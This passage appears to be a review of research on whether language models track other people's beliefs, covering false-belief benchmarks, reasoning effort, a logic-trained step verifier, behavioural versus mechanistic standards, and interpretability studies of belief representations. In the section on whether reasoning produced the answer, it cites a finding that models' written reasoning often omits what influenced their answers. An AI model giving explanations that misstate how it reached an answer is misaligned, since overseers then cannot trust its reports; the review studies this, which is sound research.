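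Phi can be 0.58 even when many right answers follow wrong reasoning. Suppose that 50 of 100 records are correct and all of those lead to correct answers (a = 50, b = 0), while half of the 50 incorrect records also lead to correct answers (c = 25, d = 25). Phi is then 0.58.

The way the measure is defined also produces some agreement between the record and the answer. A record counts as correct only if its last entry is the belief that the question asks about, so a model that copies its last entry will always answer correctly after a correct record. An easy story also makes both the record and the answer more likely to be right, even if neither influences the other. The correlation therefore can't establish that models mostly follow the logic they write down, though Nickel and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

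They also looked for what they call a placebo effect, where writing a record improves the answers even when the record is wrong. They found this in one of the six models, Mixtral, so at least some of its improvement must have come from something other than correct belief tracking.

### A new ability, or a more reliable one?

Nickel and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because they couldn't control the form of those models' reasoning. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested such models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. They could switch off Claude's reasoning, so they tested Claude with and without it.

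Every model did well on the classic tasks with or without reasoning, but scores differed more clearly on new versions of Ullman's alterations. A response got full marks if both the answer and the explanation were right, and half marks if it came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. Over the 14 questions, Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without it, and the other three averaged 64–68%.

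In one question that Claude got wrong without reasoning, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer and said that Jake would remember packing the toys himself. Claude could evidently make the right inference but didn't make it the first time. The researchers think reasoning gives it a chance to correct itself before it answers.

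De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that reasoning makes an existing ability more reliable and doesn't add a new one. They cite earlier work on other kinds of problems, which found that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach with enough attempts. If they are right, the failures Ullman found show that the older models' ability was fragile, not absent.

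The evidence is suggestive at best. Asking "Why?" may itself hint that the answer was wrong, and Claude with its reasoning switched off isn't the same as the model before reasoning training. De Haan and colleagues suggest a better comparison, giving the original model many attempts at each question and checking whether at least one is correct, but they didn't run it. With only two possible answers, repeated guessing would nearly always succeed, so the test would need questions with many possible answers.

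Even with written reasoning, no model got full marks on any of the four questions with the hardest alterations, which involved transparent containers or an object placed on something instead of in it. In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. In its reasoning, Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, even though the flower is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. But given how Claude described the task, it may instead have recognised a familiar story and stopped checking what Adu could see.

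*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* also reports results that fit the reliability view less well. The paper tested OpenAI's o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort on a reworded version of ToMi.

| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
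| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, the model got nearly all of the false-belief questions right, but it also attributed false beliefs to people who had none, so its average score didn't change. Some of the decline on true-belief questions may come from ToMi's disputed answers. On a test with only false-belief questions, the same shift would have looked like a large improvement in theory of mind.

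*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* concludes that long deliberation harms performance on difficult theory-of-mind questions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% on Hi-ToM at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored 54.9%, compared with 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't.

The limit on response length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. The study limited most responses to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 8,000 characters of English, and R1's errors cluster between about 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Many of the responses counted as wrong may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When the researchers stopped the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as we would expect if it had often been running out of room.

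In the study, removing the list of answer options raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning dropped from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the study's example, the reasoning with options jumps around trying to justify one of them, while the reasoning without options goes through the story in order. At least some written reasoning therefore seems to start from the candidate answers instead of from who saw what.

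### Using logic to check each step

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to improve answers by selecting the responses with the best reasoning. Their standard of correctness comes from dynamic epistemic logic, a formal account of how events change what people believe. *MindGames* (2023) had already used this logic to generate test problems for language models.

The logic represents beliefs with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. In each world, every person has a set of worlds that they consider possible, and they believe whatever is true in all of those worlds. For each event, every person likewise has a set of events that they consider possible, because people can be wrong about what has happened.

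Suppose John puts chocolate in a drawer while Mary watches. He leaves, and she moves it to the table.

1. Before the move, there is one world to consider. The chocolate is in the drawer, and both of them know it.
2. There are two events to consider: Mary moves the chocolate, or nothing happens. Mary knows that she moved it. John, who is away, assumes that nothing happened.
3. Combining the earlier world with each event gives two new worlds, one with the chocolate on the table (the real one) and one with it still in the drawer.
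4. In the real world, Mary considers only the table world possible, and John considers only the drawer world possible. John therefore believes that the chocolate is in the drawer. This is true in every world that Mary considers possible, so Mary believes that John believes it.

The general rule for step 4 is that, after event e happens in world w, a person considers it possible that event f happened in world v if they considered v possible in w and would consider f possible when e happens. Applying this rule after each sentence gives the correct belief at every step, however deeply the beliefs are nested.

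Wu and colleagues used this to train a verifier. They generated 20,000 questions with Hi-ToM's script and had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step reasoning for them. A program based on the logic labelled each step correct or incorrect, and they trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict these labels. At test time, a smaller model writes up to 1,024 responses to a question, and the verifier scores every step. The system adds up the scores of all responses that give the same answer, then chooses the answer with the highest total. The logic is not used at this stage, so the accuracy of the checking depends on what the verifier learned in training.

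| Model | Hi-ToM, one response | Hi-ToM, with verifier | Kosinski's tasks, one response | Kosinski's tasks, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1% | 60.9% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 81.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% | 18.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 89.4% |

Choosing the most common answer didn't improve accuracy, so the gains come from the verifier and not just from having more attempts. The verifier also improved accuracy on Wu and colleagues' second test, Kosinski's hand-written stories, which suggests that what it learned isn't entirely specific to Hi-ToM. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because most of the Hi-ToM scores with the verifier appear to be based on about 40 questions per order, and the researchers report the best of four ways of combining the step scores.

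All of these figures are for final answers, so they don't show how often the verifier judged a step correctly. It could have learned which answers Hi-ToM tends to favour, as Sarangi and Salam suspect their model did. Another experiment gives slight evidence of this. In it, the verifier chose between possible next steps while Qwen3-8B was still writing. The model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 95.0% on fourth-order questions, but fell from 96.5% to 80.0% on questions that only ask where the object is. A verifier that checked every step properly shouldn't lower accuracy on the easiest questions.

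A formal checker also depends on the rules that people give it. In the worked example in Wu and colleagues' prompt, Chloe leaves a room before Liam, and Liam later tells everyone, including Owen, that some celery is in a white bathtub. The question is where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is. The example's answer is the place where Chloe last saw it, on the grounds that public claims don't affect third-order beliefs. But the prompt also includes Hi-ToM's rule that people believe a speaker who left the room after they did. Under that rule, Owen should expect Liam to think that Chloe now believes the celery is in the bathtub, so a model that applied the rule would get the example wrong.

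### Did the reasoning produce the answer?

A model may write a flawless record of everyone's beliefs without using it to reach its answer. It could arrive at "fridge" because the story resembles ones in its training data, then write a sensible explanation that leads to that answer. De Haan and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found that models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers.

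Researchers can test this directly by changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that Sally was out of the kitchen when Anne moved the milk from the fridge to the pantry, so Sally will look in the fridge. A researcher could change the first part to "Sally watched Anne move the milk", delete everything after it, and have the model continue. If the answer becomes "pantry", it depends on that step. If it is still "fridge", the answer may not depend on the written reasoning, or the model may have detected that the new sentence contradicts the story. Editing many steps, and comparing the results with edits that should not affect the answer, would help separate these explanations.

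None of the four main studies in this section tested whether a model uses its own written reasoning to reach its answer. The closest is Lu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini, in which adding reasoning clearly changed the answers. But another model wrote that reasoning, and the result doesn't show whether that model used it too. Models trained only on answers did about as well as those that wrote out their reasoning, which gives some reason to doubt that models rely on the reasoning they write. For the long-context 7B model, the difference on fourth-order questions was less than one percentage point.

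Outside researchers can't run the editing test on some of the strongest models because they don't see the models' full reasoning. De Haan and colleagues received only summaries from Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5's summaries often left out most of the reasoning, so the researchers asked the model afterwards why it had given its answer. That explanation is new text, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

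## What would show that a model represents another person's beliefs?

People who disagree about whether language models have theory of mind often mean different things by the term. Hu and colleagues distinguish two standards. The first requires a model's answers to match people's, and the second also requires the model to reach those answers through the same kind of computation. Most studies that report theory of mind in models show matching answers, while most that reject it use altered stories as evidence that the computation is different. Both conclusions could be right because they rest on different standards.

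Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and then holds up a mirror. Those who reach for their own forehead instead of the reflection pass, because they seem to recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to pass too, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. This wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, nor would it discredit the test for children, who presumably don't follow the robot's rule.

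The Sally–Anne task has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that someone could pass it by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule predicts where Sally will look without attributing any belief to her, although it requires knowing what she saw.

### Arguments for each standard

One argument for judging models by their behaviour is that their behaviour is what affects people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that a definition of an ability should describe the problem it solves, not the method. In their view, requiring an explicit model of other minds would make sense only if such a model allowed behaviour that no other method could produce.

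Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard because no set of tests can cover every social situation. Listing everything that theory of mind allows people to do would be like listing multiplication problems one by one without asking whether the model can multiply. Knowing the method a model uses gives some idea of how it will do on problems nobody has tried.

Psychologists disagree about how people work out what others believe, which makes this question harder to answer. On the classic account, people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they use it to reason backwards from an action to a belief. Some psychologists think instead that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, and others think that people link visible cues directly to mental states. A model could match one of these accounts and not the others.

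A model could also represent beliefs in a way that no human does. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuine just because it differs from ours. This is a fair objection to requiring a human-like computation, but it doesn't make the robot's strategy genuine, because its rule would fail if the dot were on somebody else. A reasonable middle standard is that something inside the model stands for what Sally believes, separately from what is true, and that the model uses it to predict what she will do.

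### Does GPT-4o have one theory of how people act?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test whether a language model has a model of other minds, without requiring it to be human-like. They looked for three properties. The language model's predictions should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence), follow the same principles in different settings (abstractness), and agree with its explanations of the same behaviour (consistency).

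In their first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each container.

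They compared these predictions with several sets of rules. The full set takes into account what Jason believes, what he likes and how far he has to walk, and the others leave something out. GPT-4o agreed best with the full set, but this is limited evidence because the full rules predict "box" 85% of the time. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the basket has something he likes and the box doesn't. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. Still, GPT-4o agreed less with a rule that always predicts "box" than with the full set, so it must have got some of the exceptions right.

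The second setting has the same logical structure, with film genres in place of fruit and waiting in place of walking. Someone at a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. If GPT-4o applied the same theory to both settings, its estimates in one should closely predict its estimates in the other. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

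| What GPT-4o had to estimate | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes, given what they did and what they like | 0.78 |
| What the character likes, given what they did and what they believe | 0.18 |
| Both beliefs and likes, given what they did | 0.39 |

For consistency, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with its explanations in the same setting. If b is a belief, d a desire and a an action, and beliefs don't depend on desires, then

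P(b | a, d) ∝ P(a | b, d) · P(b)

Suppose Jason likes only oranges and walks to the basket. If GPT-4o predicts that he would do this only when he thinks the box contains just apples, it should infer that belief from his walk. Its inferences fell well short of matching its predictions in this way. They also fell short on an easier test, in which the researchers put the inferred belief back into the prediction question and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the action it had just explained.

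Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no theory of mind and that its predictions are unrelated to its explanations. "Unrelated" seems too strong for a model that fell short of a near-perfect score, especially as the researchers compared it with rules and not with people who had done both tasks. People might not be perfectly consistent either, and they might reasonably answer differently in the two settings, since waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. Because the right answer is usually the nearer option, much of the variation in GPT-4o's probabilities may also reflect how confident it was rather than which option it favoured.

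The correlation was strongest for beliefs, the closest of the four to what false-belief tasks test, and weakest for desires. The study tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and apparently had it answer without reasoning first, so the study's method may prove more useful than its conclusion.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model could accurately predict what someone will do and still not act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal theory of mind" and the ability to respond well to them "functional theory of mind". They think most benchmarks are broken because most measure only literal theory of mind.

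Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A player whose partner always plays rock should soon be playing paper every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure how much the model loses by not playing the best move:

regret per round = (1/T) · Σ (r*(t) − r(t))

Here T is the number of rounds, r(t) is the model's score in round t, and r*(t) is the score of the best possible player. Winning every round gives a regret of 0, and choosing moves at random gives about 1. The table's last column shows the regret a model would have had if it had always played the move that beats its own prediction.

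| | Correct predictions | Regret | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted that its opponent would play rock, but it chose its own moves as if it had made no prediction. One possible defence is that choosing at random is the best strategy in game theory, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this protects against the worst possible partner, while people want systems that adapt to the partner they actually have. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this failure to act on a correct prediction the knowing-doing gap. SimpleToM found a similar gap, in which models correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mould but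 often mispredicted what she would do.

The results are less clearly about other minds, though. Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt told it the partner's next move, so misjudging its partner can't explain that failure. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over a long history of moves.

The prediction scores are also doubtful. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves when it only had to continue a record of the game, 59.6% when the researchers asked it for the same prediction as a question, and 33.5%, no better than guessing, when it reasoned step by step. Its best score may only show that it can continue a list in which the same word keeps appearing.

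A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It predicted only 63.7% of moves, but its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the simple program's. Its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own. A model can therefore be good at predicting moves and poor at choosing its own, or the reverse, so a test of one ability is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

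However, neither ability requires representing a belief. A partner that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking, and the simple program, which learns from counts of past moves and the rewards that followed, beat every model in the table. A functional test would provide stronger evidence about theory of mind if the partner's best move depended on something the partner had missed.

### Looking inside the model

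Behavioural tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but there may always be another one. Researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings can instead look directly for a representation of the other person's beliefs.

A language model divides text into tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

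The easiest way to examine a model's activations is to train a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as whether a character's belief is true. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that they could identify different characters' beliefs. But a classifier may find information that the model never uses.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers run the model again on a sentence in which the colour is red, then copy a small part of the activations from the second run into the first, leaving the rest unchanged. If the answer changes to "red", the copied part controls which colour the model gives.

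Zhu and colleagues also altered the belief representations they had decoded, and this substantially changed the model's performance. The result shows that these representations affect the model's answers, but not how the model gets from the story to an answer. Three later studies tried to trace those steps.

### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories like this one. Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer". If asked what he believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can observe what Carla does.

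The researchers found a mechanism, which they call a lookback, that the models use to answer. One copy of a label stays next to a piece of information in the story, and another copy appears at a later token. An attention head matches the two copies and brings the information to the later token.

The labels don't contain names. They record order, such as first character, second object or first drink. Three lookbacks use them:

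- **Binding lookback:** at the word "beer", the model stores the labels for Bob and the bottle next to the label for the first drink. A question about Bob and the bottle produces the same two labels, and matching them retrieves "first drink".
- **Answer lookback:** the model uses "first drink" to find the word "beer".
- **Visibility lookback:** the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" gets a label of its own. Later tokens use it to retrieve information about Carla, so that what she knows becomes available for questions about Bob.

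This is where the researchers found each piece of information in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | Token | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob", "bottle" | First character, first object |
| 33–38 | "beer" | The labels for Bob and the bottle, with the label for the first drink |
| 34–52 | End of the prompt | The label of the drink that answers the question |
| After 56 | End of the prompt | The drink itself |

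The best evidence for the labels comes from an intervention. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In another story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the tea story into the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if they had copied the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both stories, because they had copied "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

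Memorising which answers go with which stories would not by itself explain this behaviour. The researchers saw the effect consistently across 80 pairs of stories and found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Prakash and colleagues tested the visibility lookback by taking activations from a story where one character can observe the other and copying them into a story where that character can't. The answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink when they replaced the activations of the visibility sentence in layers 10–23 or those of the question after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to replace both. This fits the ticket idea, because changing only one half leaves two halves that don't match. What this lookback retrieves about the other character is less certain, and they call their account of it speculative.

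Whether this amounts to tracking beliefs depends partly on the stories. Each container is filled once and its contents never change, so a character may not know what is inside but never has a false belief about it. The link between Bob, the bottle and the beer could be just a record of who did what, since a question about what Bob poured would have the same answer. The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. Only the visibility lookback clearly separates what Bob knows from what he did, and even there, who can observe whom is explicit in the story.

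Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same mechanism with BigToM stories, whose characters do have false beliefs. They couldn't repeat all their experiments with these stories, because changing one detail often makes the rest of the story incoherent.

### The same place for beliefs and facts

In July 2026, Steele and colleagues studied how a model keeps a false belief separate from the truth. Their stories are even shorter: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

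The researchers found that the model uses the same small part of its activations, which they call a value slot, for both Anna's belief about the colour and the real colour. They located the slot by finding which part of the activations to copy to change the model's answers about Anna's belief. Copying the same part also changed its answers about reality, with 87–95% of the full effect.

A second part of the activations at the end of the question, called a router, determines which colour the model retrieves. To test this, the researchers copied the router from a separate text about someone's belief, involving a different object and colour. Suppose that text says someone believes a hat is green. If the model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red", the copied router makes it answer "blue", the colour someone believes the cup is. It doesn't answer "green", so the router makes the model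 use a belief but doesn't supply the belief's content. This worked every time. A different router switches answers from belief to reality, and neither router produces much of the other's effect.

Removing the belief router reduced OLMo-2's accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The study also shows why reading activations isn't enough. A classifier identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but the slot that controlled the answer didn't use this information.

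The text states Anna's belief in these examples. In other stories, the model had to infer a character's belief from what the character saw. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol sees, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief 99% of the time. The model stored the inferred belief in largely the same slot as a stated one. The researchers showed that the answer depends on the sentence about what Carol sees, but they didn't locate the components that make this inference, so it is still unclear how the model gets from "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" to "blue".

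### False beliefs, old photographs and Python

A slot that holds both beliefs and facts raises the question of whether anything in the model is specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this by comparing three tasks:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
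- **Photograph:** someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and then Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Code:** a Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In all three tasks, something keeps its old value after the world changes. Each task also has a version in which the value is up to date, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it. Any change to the list then appears under both names.

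Sahin and colleagues copied the output of each of Qwen2.5-14B's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, from one version to the other. Heads in layers 29–35, which they call divergence heads, had the most effect on whether the model used the old value or the current one. A mostly separate group in layers 36–46 retrieved the answer. When both the version and the correct answer changed, adding the two sets of effects predicted the combined result almost perfectly (r = 0.98).

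The same divergence heads mattered in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief task correlated with their effects in the photograph task at 0.76 and in the code task at 0.87. The researchers then took the signal for "old value" from one task and added it to 22 of these heads in another. The table shows how far this moved the model's preference towards the old value, compared with using the task's own signal.

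| Source of the signal | Effect on belief questions | Effect on photograph questions | Effect on code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal from the photograph task worked on the belief task at least as well as the belief task's own signal, and a signal from the Python task had three-quarters of the effect. Transfer was weaker in the other columns. The Python signal, for example, had little effect on the photograph task, so the tasks probably share only some of their mechanisms.

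A signal meaning "use the first location mentioned" could explain the story results just as well as one meaning "this belief is out of date", because the old location always comes first in the belief and photograph stories. This simpler signal would be close to the word-order rules that solved the 2018 test. The Python programs separate the two explanations, and there the divergence heads responded to whether the list was a true copy, not to the position of the answer. That makes the simpler explanation less likely for the stories but doesn't rule it out.

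### Tracking beliefs or looking them up?

These studies found what looks like a well-labelled record of the story, which the model uses when it is asked a question. None found anything like a table of beliefs that the model updates after every event.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is because a model reads a text in order, before it has the question. Working out every character's belief about everything at that stage would be wasteful, so it makes sense to label the important details and look them up later. Steele and colleagues similarly conclude that the model rereads the colour from the story when it needs it. The divergence signal is also consistent with this explanation, because Sahin and colleagues measured it at the last token of the prompt, where it steers later heads towards the old location or the new one.

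A token's activations can depend only on what comes before it, so the model must link Bob, the bottle and the beer before the question. It organises events as it reads, but seems to work out what somebody believes only once it reaches the question.

If the milk story works the same way, then after Anne moves the milk, the model would have "fridge" and "pantry", each with labels, and would use a question about Sally to select one of them. It would not have a separate entry for Sally's belief that the milk is in the fridge. A model that correctly answers an intermediate probe about where Sally thought the milk was may therefore have worked that out only in response to the probe. The answer shows that the model can reconstruct her earlier belief, but not that it had been keeping track of it.

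The evidence for lookup depends partly on where researchers intervened in the prompt. An experiment that intervenes only at the end can't detect a belief that the model updated in the middle. A better test would replace the activations for the sentence in which Anne moves the milk with those from a story in which Sally is watching, and leave the rest of the story alone. If this changed later answers about where Sally will look, what she would say and whether she will be surprised, it would suggest that the model had represented her belief when it processed that sentence.

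A model that looks up a person's beliefs only when asked about them could still have theory of mind. As Hu and colleagues note, psychologists still debate whether people work out each other's beliefs automatically. In practice, though, such a model could easily miss a misunderstanding that nobody mentions.

### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

Brain imaging gives some reason to think that people have specialised machinery for reasoning about beliefs. The right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs, although some researchers dispute what this means. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the model, but they add that this doesn't rule it out, since their method identified what the tasks share.

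*Mechanist* (2026) identifies separate groups of attention heads that matter for two kinds of belief task in the Pythia and OLMo models, and traces how they develop during training. These heads may also matter for tasks about photographs, so only a comparison like Sahin and colleagues' can show whether they are specific to reasoning about minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Franke, 2026) looks for a middle possibility, in which models use the same mechanisms to reason about mental states and to work out what a speaker means.

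Using the same mechanism for beliefs and for other tasks seems a weak objection by itself. People presumably use ordinary memory to recall where Sally left her marble, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand her. Requiring a model to have a dedicated mechanism would be close to the chauvinism described above. It matters more whether the general mechanism gets the right input and whether the model uses the result correctly.

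The input is the part these studies explain least. A photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, but to know that Alice's belief is out of date, a model has to work out that she had driven off before the truck moved, and that information must reach the divergence heads. Prakash and colleagues' stories state who can observe whom, and Steele and colleagues didn't locate the components that work out what a character believes from what the character saw. If a model has anything specific to minds, this step is a likely place for it. Earlier tests also found many of the errors at this step.

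The result matters because a belief, unlike a photograph, combines with a desire to lead someone to act. The same belief should explain where Alice drives, what she tells a friend and why she is annoyed when she arrives. None of the three studies checked whether changing one internal state in a model changes its answers about all of these together. Such a test would combine the consistency that Muchovej and colleagues looked for with an intervention that shows where it comes from. A positive result would be much stronger evidence that the model represents Alice's belief than a change in one word.

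### Small models and tidy stories

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and all are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on closed models because they have no access to the activations. Among small models, Steele and colleagues found that those with 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably say what Carol believed, while those with 7 billion could. A much larger model might use the same mechanism more reliably, or it might have learned a different one. Models that reason at length can also write a character's beliefs into their own text and read them back.

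The stories have to be simple because the method depends on pairs of texts that differ in exactly one respect. Prakash and colleagues' stories have two characters and two objects, Steele and colleagues use a handful of colours, and Sahin and colleagues have three story templates with one change each. When there are only two possible locations, a signal that points to the right one is hard to distinguish from a general push away from the current one. Three or more locations, or two characters with different outdated beliefs, would separate the two. Sahin and colleagues haven't yet tried their interventions on ExploreToM's stories, which have more varied events.

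Prakash and colleagues also ran their interventions only on stories that the model answered correctly. This is a sensible way to study how a model succeeds, but it leaves open what happens when it fails. With a transparent container, for example, the visibility lookback might never start, or it might retrieve the right contents but the model might still answer from the label. These quite different failures would produce the same wrong answer.

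Even a complete map of the activations would need interpreting. Hu and colleagues warn that researchers decide in advance which features to look for and what to call them. We could label what we find in layers 34–52 "what Carla believes" if the question was about her belief, or "the first or second drink" if we describe only what the experiment changed.
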